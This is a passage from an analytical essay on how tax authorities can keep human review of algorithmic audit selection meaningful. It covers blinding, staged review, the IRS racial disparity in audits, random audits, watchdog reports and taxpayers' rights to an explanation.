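The content of an explanation probably matters more than whether there is one. Explanations had no significant effect in the police experiment by Selten and colleagues. One of them was that robbers often flee by the highway, a general pattern that an officer can't check against the case at hand. In its review of earlier research, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that explanations stop people from accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. It also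 describes a study in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while links to sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones.

A tax officer who reads that a declared wage is €4,000 below the employer's figure, with a link to the employer's record, can check the flag in a minute. If the reason given is only that "taxpayers with this profile often make errors", the officer has nothing to check. The flag on the home buyer's deduction falls in between, because it is a prediction but points to a document that can show whether the prediction is right.

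Another kind of explanation might help officers judge the selection itself. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compared parole decisions people made alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a fairness explanation. It reports that the fairness explanations made decisions fairer. A tax officer could similarly learn that a rule flags one group three times as often as another, though the authority would have to measure this first.

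### How much blinding can hide

Withholding the score does little if the officer still gets a list of points to check. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an AI listed treatment options for clinicians to consider without recommending any of them. The share of clinicians who chose a listed plan rose from 15.6% to 38.5%. When the listed plans were poor, it still rose from 1.8% to 17.8%, and the effects of good and poor lists were not statistically significantly different. A list of points could similarly steer a tax officer.

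American child welfare agencies avoid part of the problem by having different people select and investigate cases. In Allegheny County, call screeners see a family's risk score, but according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), investigators and later caseworkers never do. The score can therefore influence which families get a visit without directly influencing what the investigator concludes.

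The trial in *Better Together?* had a similar division and good results. Only the teams that chose which families to investigate could consult the algorithm. Children in cases where the teams had access to it had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the control group, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. The teams didn't follow the score mechanically. Their notes suggest that it drew their attention to facts that weren't used to calculate it, such as recent changes in the family. They also knew what kind of data went into the score.

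A tax authority could likewise let a small team see the scores and pass the selected returns to other officers without the scores. The team would need training, because using a score doesn't teach people how it works. Allegheny's screeners told researchers that they did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some entered slightly different data to try to find out. For many of the highest scores, the county now shows the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number and preselects an investigation. This probably pushes screeners towards investigating more strongly than a number would.

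An officer who handles only flagged returns also knows that each one was flagged. To hide this, the authority has to mix in unmarked random returns. A few of the bodies that Drouen and colleagues interviewed add random cases. One interviewee argued that staff who see only offenders start to believe that people are inclined to offend, so they also need to see people who comply.

How much the authority gives up by hiding the flags depends on how well it wants to hide them. In the invented example, 22% of flagged returns and 2% of all returns contain an error.

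| Random returns on a list of 100 | Errors on the list | Chance that any one return has a flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 22 | 100% |
| 10 | 20 | 90% |
| 50 | 12 | 50% |

With ten random returns, the list contains only two fewer errors, but the officer can still safely assume that almost every return has a flag. Fifty random returns hide the flags much better, but the list contains little more than half as many errors as it would without them. More people with correct returns may also have to send in documents.

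Random returns wouldn't change this officer's view of taxpayers much either, since 78 of every 100 flagged returns are already correct. The interviewee's argument is stronger for an accurate instrument. If 90% of flagged returns contained errors, replacing 20 of every 100 with random ones would reduce the share of errors the officer sees to 72%. (Unmarked random returns also allow a fairer test of the instrument, because officers can't look harder at the flagged ones.)

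Another body in the study does not want its instrument to be right more than half the time, because it fears that a higher rate would mean focusing too narrowly on certain groups. This is a poor safeguard, since an instrument that is wrong half the time can still select mostly people from one group, and those it wrongly selects have to put up with the checks.

Some reasons for selecting a return are also evidence about it. An officer can't assess a declared wage properly without the employer's figure, even if the return was flagged because the two didn't match. A sensible form of blinding would give officers the data on file for every return, including those selected at random, and withhold only the flag and the prediction behind it.

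### Deciding before seeing the advice

An authority can also show officers the flag only after they have made a first judgement. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that features that force people to think for themselves have reduced overreliance on AI. Matschak and colleagues recommend that people record their own judgement before they see an AI's explanation.

*Thinking Twice* (2026) uses this order in an experiment where people solve brain teasers with ChatGPT, citing work by Green and Chen from 2019. It lets participants skip the first answer, on the principle that people should be able to avoid a nudge easily. Most tax officers with a backlog would probably soon stop giving a first answer if they could skip it, so it would have to be compulsory for them.

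Experts who have made their own estimate still move towards the algorithm's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, once on their own and once with an AI's figure. On average they moved about halfway to the AI's figure, and further under time pressure. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 10% chance that a return is wrong, then sees a score of 0.9 and takes it to mean 90%. Moving halfway would bring the officer's estimate to 50%. An estimate of 50% would be reasonable if the score were as reliable as the officer's own reading, but far too high if only 22% of returns with that score contained an error.

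The participants in Matschak and colleagues' experiment also gave their own answers first. Over twelve tasks, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one about once and corrected a mistake 0.6 times, on average. Recording a first judgement therefore makes bad changes visible but doesn't prevent them.

### A review in three stages

In a staged review, the officer first receives the home buyer's return and the data on file, without a flag, score or list of points. The officer sees that another adult lives at the address and wonders whether the buyer receives rent. The officer writes down this question, the documents that would settle it and an estimate of the chance that the return is wrong, but doesn't contact the buyer yet.

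In the second stage, the system shows the officer that it flagged the return because buyers often make mistakes in their first mortgage deduction. It also shows when the authority last tested that claim. The officer, who had not looked closely at the deduction, now adds a request for the bank's annual statement. The system keeps the original notes and marks this request as a later addition. The buyer then gets one letter with both questions.

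In the third stage, the officer decides the case and records separately whether the return contained an error and whether the flag pointed to it. Here the deduction was correct but the rent was missing, so the return contained an error that the flag did not point to. If the officer recorded only that there was an error, the missing rent would count as a success for the mortgage rule. The officer also notes whether the flag changed the first judgement, and why.

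| Stage | What it can catch | What it can miss | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind reading | Errors that no selection rule covers | Errors that the officer would notice only with the flag | Time to read the whole return |
| Flag and reasons | The officer's own oversights, and flags based on old or mistaken data | Flaws in a rule that fits the officer's own beliefs | Some anchoring on the flag |
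| Recorded decision | Rules that rarely point to the real error, and officers who always give way to the flag | Errors in returns that nobody opened | Time to fill in the record and for someone to study it |

The first stage takes the most time. If a blind reading takes 20 minutes longer than checking a list of points, the 6,300 flagged returns in the example would take another 2,100 hours, more than a full-time officer works in a year. The authority could use the staged review for a random tenth of the flagged returns, which would take 210 extra hours. This wouldn't protect taxpayers outside the sample, but it would show how often flags change officers' minds. To find out whether those changes improve officers' judgments, other experts would have to assess some of the same returns independently.

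A staged review is also unnecessary for many simple flags. If a wage doesn't match the employer's record, the officer can look up which figure is right. The extra time is better spent on returns that require judgement, such as those where a self-employed person claims travel costs.

The record in the third stage could do harm if disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. In the earlier example about blame, ten extra minutes on the override form made it easier to follow every flag. Officers should therefore have to give a reason whether they agree or disagree. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarizes replies to the Dutch regulator's consultation. Respondents suggest letting reviewers record their disagreement with an algorithm, but warn against shifting responsibility to individual reviewers when mistakes often come from broader choices.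 If managers used the record to find someone to blame, officers would have a reason to agree with the flag.

None of these experiments tested the full sequence on tax officers, so its benefits remain a reasonable guess. A tax authority could test it by assigning flagged returns at random to staged or ordinary review.

### Whether it would satisfy the regulator

Complete blinding conflicts with the Dutch regulator's 2024 advice that the officer must be able to judge whether a selection was justified. It is easier to reconcile with the later demand that officers understand the instrument "in outline", because an authority could teach officers how its instruments work in general without telling them which returns were flagged.

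Drouen and colleagues summarise a criticism by the legal scholar Çapkurt that the regulator emphasises what the officer knows, while the EU's Court of Justice emphasises how far the profile influences what the officer does. Blinding does better on the court's test, because an officer who never saw a score can't have followed it when assessing the tax. But the score still decided which taxpayers the officer would check, and a fully blinded officer can't correct that.

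A staged review could meet both demands. The officer would record an initial view of the case before seeing the flag, then examine the reason for it. This works only if the authority can give a reason. The Dutch tax authority cannot do so for the instruments whose criteria nobody documented. The officer also needs the power to drop the case and enough time to consider it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announced the regulator's guidance on human intervention, warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the decision.

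The regulator also wants authorities to tell people why they were selected if the selection affected how staff handled their case, and to do so no later than when they announce the decision. A fully blinded officer can't explain this, so someone else would have to write that part of the letter. In a staged review, the officer who knows the file can explain the selection after the second stage.

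## Checks that do not depend on the individual officer

Even an officer who handles every return carefully can be part of an unfair selection process. Some errors show up only when someone compares thousands of files, including those of people the authority never checked. An authority needs statistics, tests and outside critics to find these errors.

### Errors that no single file reveals

The US tax authority, the IRS, does not ask taxpayers about their race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless found that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, based on about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits.

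They estimated each taxpayer's race from first name, surname and neighbourhood. Suppose a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black Americans as among others, their surname is three times as common, and living in their neighbourhood is four times as common. Together, these clues multiply the odds that the taxpayer is Black by 24. About 12% of Americans are Black, so the odds rise from 12:88 to 288:88, a probability of 77%. This calculation assumes that the three clues are independent once race is known, which is not quite true.

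Elzayn and colleagues then calculated the gap in two ways. The first counts a taxpayer with a 77% probability of being Black as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. It gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points, which is an understatement because the method blurs the two groups. The second fits a straight line to the audit rates at different probabilities and compares its two ends. It gave a gap of 1.34 points, which is an overstatement if names and neighbourhoods are linked to audits for other reasons, such as poverty. The true gap should therefore lie between the two figures. That range is wide, but even its lower end is a large gap. To test this reasoning, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where people had stated their own race.

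Around 70% of the gap arises because the IRS audits Black claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports working people with low and middle incomes, more often than other claimants. Black taxpayers are also more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audits claimants more than most people, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap. Black claimants also faced more audits than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

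The main cause seems to be what the IRS chose to predict. Its main program for selecting EITC claimants targets overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays out even to people who owe no tax. The IRS keeps the details confidential, so Elzayn and colleagues trained two models of their own on random audits and simulated the selection.

| How EITC claimants are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Selected returns with underreported tax | Average underreported tax |
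| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the IRS in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – | – |
| By predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | 89% | $5,952 |
| By predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | 90% | $10,164 |

Changing the target reversed the gap. The largest amounts of unpaid tax come from self-employed people who hide so much income that they seem poor enough to qualify for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Overclaimed credits often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. This mistake is more common among Black claimants, perhaps partly because fewer of them are married and the rules prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child.

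The target explains only part of the gap in audit rates. If the IRS could select the claimants who had actually overclaimed the most, the audit rates would be 2.31% for Black claimants and 1.23% for others, a much smaller gap than the actual one. Flaws in the predictions probably account for some of the rest.

An officer handling these cases would have had little chance of noticing a problem with how they were selected. Suppose a father claims a credit for a nephew who lived with his grandmother for most of the year. The officer asks for school records, finds the mistake and correctly disallows the credit. The file doesn't include the father's race or any record of a plumber who hid $60,000 in income and wasn't audited.

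Money partly explains the choice of target. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Predicting total underreported tax would raise the share of these audits that go to such business returns from 3% to 93%, so the average audit would cost about $345 instead of $33. But it would also find about $4,200 more in underreported tax, so the extra cost is a poor argument against the change. A shortage of examiners who can audit a business is a better argument, at least in the short term.

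A first version of the study came out in January 2023. In May the IRS commissioner told the Senate that the agency's own initial research supported the finding. In September the commissioner announced that the IRS would substantially cut mail audits of people claiming the EITC and certain other credits, and change how it selects people for those audits. The study covers tax years up to 2018, so it cannot show whether these changes narrowed the gap.

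Black and colleagues found a similar problem with income. In the years they studied, the IRS audited the lowest earners about as often as the highest, although errors become more frequent and larger as income rises. More flexible models that predicted whether a return understated tax by at least $200 were more accurate, but moved audits from high earners to middle earners. Such a model treats a $300 error and a $300,000 error the same. When the researchers predicted the amount of understated tax instead, audits shifted towards high earners and brought in significantly more revenue.

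The researchers also tried standard methods for making algorithms fairer, which reduced some of the differences between income groups but lost a lot of revenue. Requiring audit rates to rise with income lost much less. Choosing audits only by return on investment, however, concentrated them almost entirely on low earners, because the IRS can audit those taxpayers cheaply by mail. Managers decide whether the algorithm predicts errors, dollar amounts or profit, and their choice affects who gets audited before any officer opens a file.

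### Random audits and tests before use

Checking a random sample of unflagged returns is the most direct way to find out what an instrument misses. In the earlier invented example, 600 of the 93,700 unflagged returns (0.64%) contain errors, so officers who check 1,000 of them will find about six. That number varies by chance, so the authority's estimate based on it would also vary around the true detection rate of 70%.

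| Unflagged returns checked | Errors found on average | Range in about 95% of samples | Estimated detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 6 | 2 to 11 | 58% to 88% |
| 10,000 | 64 | 49 to 79 | 65% to 75% |

The smaller sample can rule out a severe failure, such as an instrument that misses most errors, but it cannot show whether this year's rules are slightly better than last year's or whether the instrument works equally well for different groups. Even Elzayn and colleagues had to combine five years of IRS random audits to get 71,878 cases.

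Random checks also reduce the number of errors that officers correct. The same officers would find about 6 errors in 1,000 random checks and about 222 in 1,000 flagged returns, so they give up about 216 corrections to learn what the instrument misses. They also check about 994 people whose returns are correct. An authority can reduce this burden by first comparing the returns with data it already holds, but that would not find undeclared cash.

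Officers also carry out the random audits, so the results include some of their mistakes, such as treating a missing receipt as an error. Having two officers independently assess some of the returns would show where they disagree, though both could still miss a well-hidden error.

The IRS has run a pilot that uses AI to choose the sample for its research audits. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the documentation of these sampling models incomplete. This matters because researchers can weight such a sample correctly only if they know each return's chance of selection.

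Section 88(5) of the German Fiscal Code allows tax authorities to use automated risk management systems but sets minimum requirements. Officials must comprehensively check a sufficient number of randomly selected cases. They must also check the cases that the system flags, and be able to select others themselves. The authorities must regularly review whether the system achieves its aims.

This combination is sensible because the random cases can reveal errors that the system did not flag and no official suspected. But the law does not define a "sufficient" number, and its secrecy rule makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the random sample is big enough. An authority has reason to be careful about publishing current detection rates for a particular tax, since a low rate might tempt people to cheat, but that does not justify hiding whether a review took place or how many returns it covered.

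Authorities can test a new algorithm before they use it by running it on returns they have already audited at random. With the two simulated models above, developers could see who would be selected and how much tax each model would find before anyone received a letter. The test works only if somebody thinks to compare the relevant groups and has the data to do so. It also cannot show how officers will treat the list. In Senegal, inspectors did not do many of the audits the algorithm selected.

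### What monitoring can detect

Once an instrument is in use, an authority can track its hit rate and how often officers override it. The IRS uses the reverse of the hit rate, the "no-change rate", which is the share of audits that leave the tax unchanged. A rising no-change rate is a warning that the instrument is wasting officers' time and bothering people who filed correctly.

But about 89% of the returns chosen by one simulated model for EITC claimants, and 90% of those chosen by the other, contained underreported tax. A manager who watched only this hit rate would have missed the $4,200 difference in the average amount and the reversal of the racial gap. Monitoring should therefore include amounts, costs and results for different groups.

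Timing can also distort the figures. According to IRS management, audits without a change tend to close faster, so the no-change rate looks too high at first and falls later. This explanation appears in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the watchdog for the IRS. HMRC's child benefit checks had the same timing problem. A fair comparison follows cases opened in the same period until nearly all of them have closed.

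Override rates are harder to interpret, because a low rate can mean that the flags are good or that officers defer to the algorithm. To find out which, the authority has to recheck some of the flags officers followed and some they dropped. A sudden change in the rate is more informative. If overrides fall by half in the month after managers introduce a longer form for overrides, the form is probably the reason, rather than an improvement in the algorithm.

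A tax authority can also plant test cases with known answers among the real ones. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The authority could flag a return that experts have confirmed is correct and see whether the officer dismisses the flag. Unlike an override rate, this directly measures whether the review catches a mistake.

Suppose officers wrongly uphold one in five such flags. An officer who gets five test cases has a 33% chance of making no mistakes, so five cases are too few to judge one person. But if 50 officers get five each, the authority can expect about 50 mistakes in 250 cases, give or take 12, which is enough to show that the review has a problem. Managers who used the results to rank individual officers would often punish them for bad luck and give them a reason to try to spot the test cases.

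Planted cases work best where the answer is on file, as when a reported wage matches the employer's record. They work badly when an officer would normally write to the taxpayer, because someone then has to invent the taxpayer's replies. They also test only for mistakes that the designers thought of. For example, a planted return that claims a child would not have revealed the racial gap in EITC audits.

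### Watchdogs and public registers

TIGTA reported in 2025 that the IRS had no process for evaluating whether its AI models selected audits better than earlier methods. One of these models had replaced officers who sorted individual tax returns by hand. The IRS reassigned 14 of them to audits, which management estimated could bring in about $26.1 million in extra tax a year. This may well be a good use of their time, but the IRS removed them from the selection without routinely testing the model that replaced them.

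The IRS had trained the models on current returns and not on past audit results, with good reason, since past results cover only the returns that someone chose to audit. TIGTA wanted the IRS to also use audit results to monitor and refine the models. Using them for monitoring is safer than training on them, provided the IRS also has a random sample for comparison.

TIGTA, a watchdog that can look across thousands of files, has long disagreed with the IRS about how to use audit results. In *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation* (2019), TIGTA argued that the IRS should use them to improve the score it had long used to rank returns, but the IRS saw nothing in the reported results that it could act on. TIGTA (2021) recommended studying closed mail audits to find the issues that caused the most serious errors. The IRS disagreed, saying it already used past results to select cases.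 In 2025 it agreed to use them in monitoring the models, subject to new Treasury guidance and to staffing, which TIGTA cannot make it increase.

TIGTA published a further report, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices* (report number 2026-208-059), in September 2026. Targeted News Service dates it to 24 September. Bracken (2026) describes its findings in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*.

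TIGTA looked at the documentation for five AI uses. One had documents describing how the IRS had tested the data, and the other four had no testing documentation. Staff told TIGTA that they had completed the checks but had not prioritised writing down or standardising the procedures. Five cases are too few to describe the whole agency, and they were not necessarily tools for selecting audits. Missing documentation does not prove that the tests were bad, but nobody can repeat an undocumented test after the model changes or the person who ran it leaves.

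Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, adds that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some uses of AI. The IRS agreed with TIGTA's recommendations and promised to complete impact assessments for its high-impact AI systems by November 2026. Under a governance policy from February, the IRS is supposed to have all high-impact uses independently reviewed and to monitor their performance. The policy also lets officials certify pilot projects that skip one or more minimum risk practices. This makes sense for a small trial, but someone has to make sure the pilot does not become routine while still skipping them.

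Public registers let people outside the government ask about tools they would otherwise not know existed, but the registers are incomplete. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, of which 65 were too sensitive to publish or were research projects exempt from publication. FedScoop counted 61 IRS entries in the Treasury's public inventory, which matches the remainder. GAO's *Inside the IRS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that some tools were missing from the agency's inventory and that more than a quarter of the entries stated no expected benefit.

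Registers also go out of date. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, from the National Taxpayers Union, an American advocacy group, suggests publishing the inventory at regular intervals or with a visible edit history. This would cost little and would show when a tool appeared or changed. Still, an entry that describes a tool's purpose does not show whom the tool selects. Elzayn and colleagues found the racial gap because the Treasury and the IRS gave them access to tax data, which no register contains.

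### The taxpayer as a check

Taxpayers know facts that neither the officer nor the model has, and they have a strong reason to point out mistakes that cost them money. To do so, they need to know about the decision, understand it, and have an affordable way to dispute it.

American taxpayers can appeal to an office within the IRS or go to federal court. But about 70% of audits take place by mail, and if no reply arrives in time, the IRS generally disallows the item under audit. About two-thirds of EITC audits start before the IRS has paid the refund, so a family may have to argue its case while waiting for money it needs for rent. People with low incomes also have more trouble understanding the letter, finding documents and getting expert help.

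Someone who never opens the audit letter can lose a credit they were entitled to. The IRS records this as a change to the return, which raises the hit rate. An authority should count these cases separately from those where an officer found evidence of a mistake. A low number of appeals does not show that the decisions were right, since people may have given up.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her too great a risk. The court ruled that she was entitled to know, in a concise and intelligible form, which of her personal data the agency had used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough. The agency could, for example, tell her how much different data would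 have changed the result.

An explanation of this kind could help a parent who learns that a shorter distance to the childcare centre would have kept the score below the threshold, because the parent can then check whether the authority has the right address. The court also ruled out blanket refusals based on trade secrecy. An organisation that wants to protect its secrets must show them to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. Tax authorities could use the same procedure for sensitive selection rules, though EU law lets national legislators restrict access in order to protect taxation.

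However, this right applies only to decisions that a computer in effect takes alone. If an officer's review is meaningful, the taxpayer may have no right under the ruling to learn how the score worked. The authority could thus use the officer's review to avoid both the ban on automated decisions and having to explain the score. Dutch taxpayers have somewhat better protection in principle, because the regulator expects authorities to give people enough information about risk selection even when an officer reviews it.

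An explanation also covers only one person's case. The father who claimed his nephew could learn that the IRS doubted where the child lived, but not that Black claimants were almost three times as likely to get such a letter.

### Green's case for institutional oversight

In his 2022 article, Ben Green proposed moving the main responsibility from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one for the decision and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The agency could start only after the public had been able to examine this justification and a democratic process had approved it.

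A tax authority could no longer simply say that an officer reviews every flag. It would have to show, for instance, that officers in a trial dismissed most wrong flags with the time and information they would normally have. If they did not, the authority would have to change the review or stop using the tool. The burden of proof would fall on the authority because it can run the trial. This requirement would also have exposed the flaw in HMRC's plan to have temporary staff suspend child benefit without looking at payroll records.

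One objection to parliamentary approval is that it would be slow. The Dutch tax authority has 102 selection instruments and revises its income tax rules every year, and a parliament could not sensibly debate each new threshold for mortgage interest. It could approve an instrument's purpose, the kinds of data and the required tests, and leave smaller changes to the authority. The authority would then have an incentive to describe large changes as small ones, so someone independent would have to check those descriptions.

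Secrecy is a harder problem, because disclosing the exact rules at a public hearing would help people evade them, but if the rules were withheld, participants might approve something nobody understands. A regulator or a closed parliamentary committee could examine the details, though this would be less open than Green wants.

Institutions can fail in the same ways officers do. Australian departments misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt, and the IRS promised to act on several TIGTA findings only if it had the staff. An institution also cannot decide from statistics whether one home buyer's deduction is correct, so someone still has to read the bank statement.

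Democratic approval might not have prevented the racial gap in American audits. Elzayn and colleagues trace the high audit rate for EITC claimants to a deal in 1997, when House Republicans agreed to preserve funding for the credit and the Clinton administration accepted tougher enforcement in return. Elected politicians had made that choice openly. Green's demand for evidence would probably have helped more than another vote if it had included testing who would be audited under each possible target.
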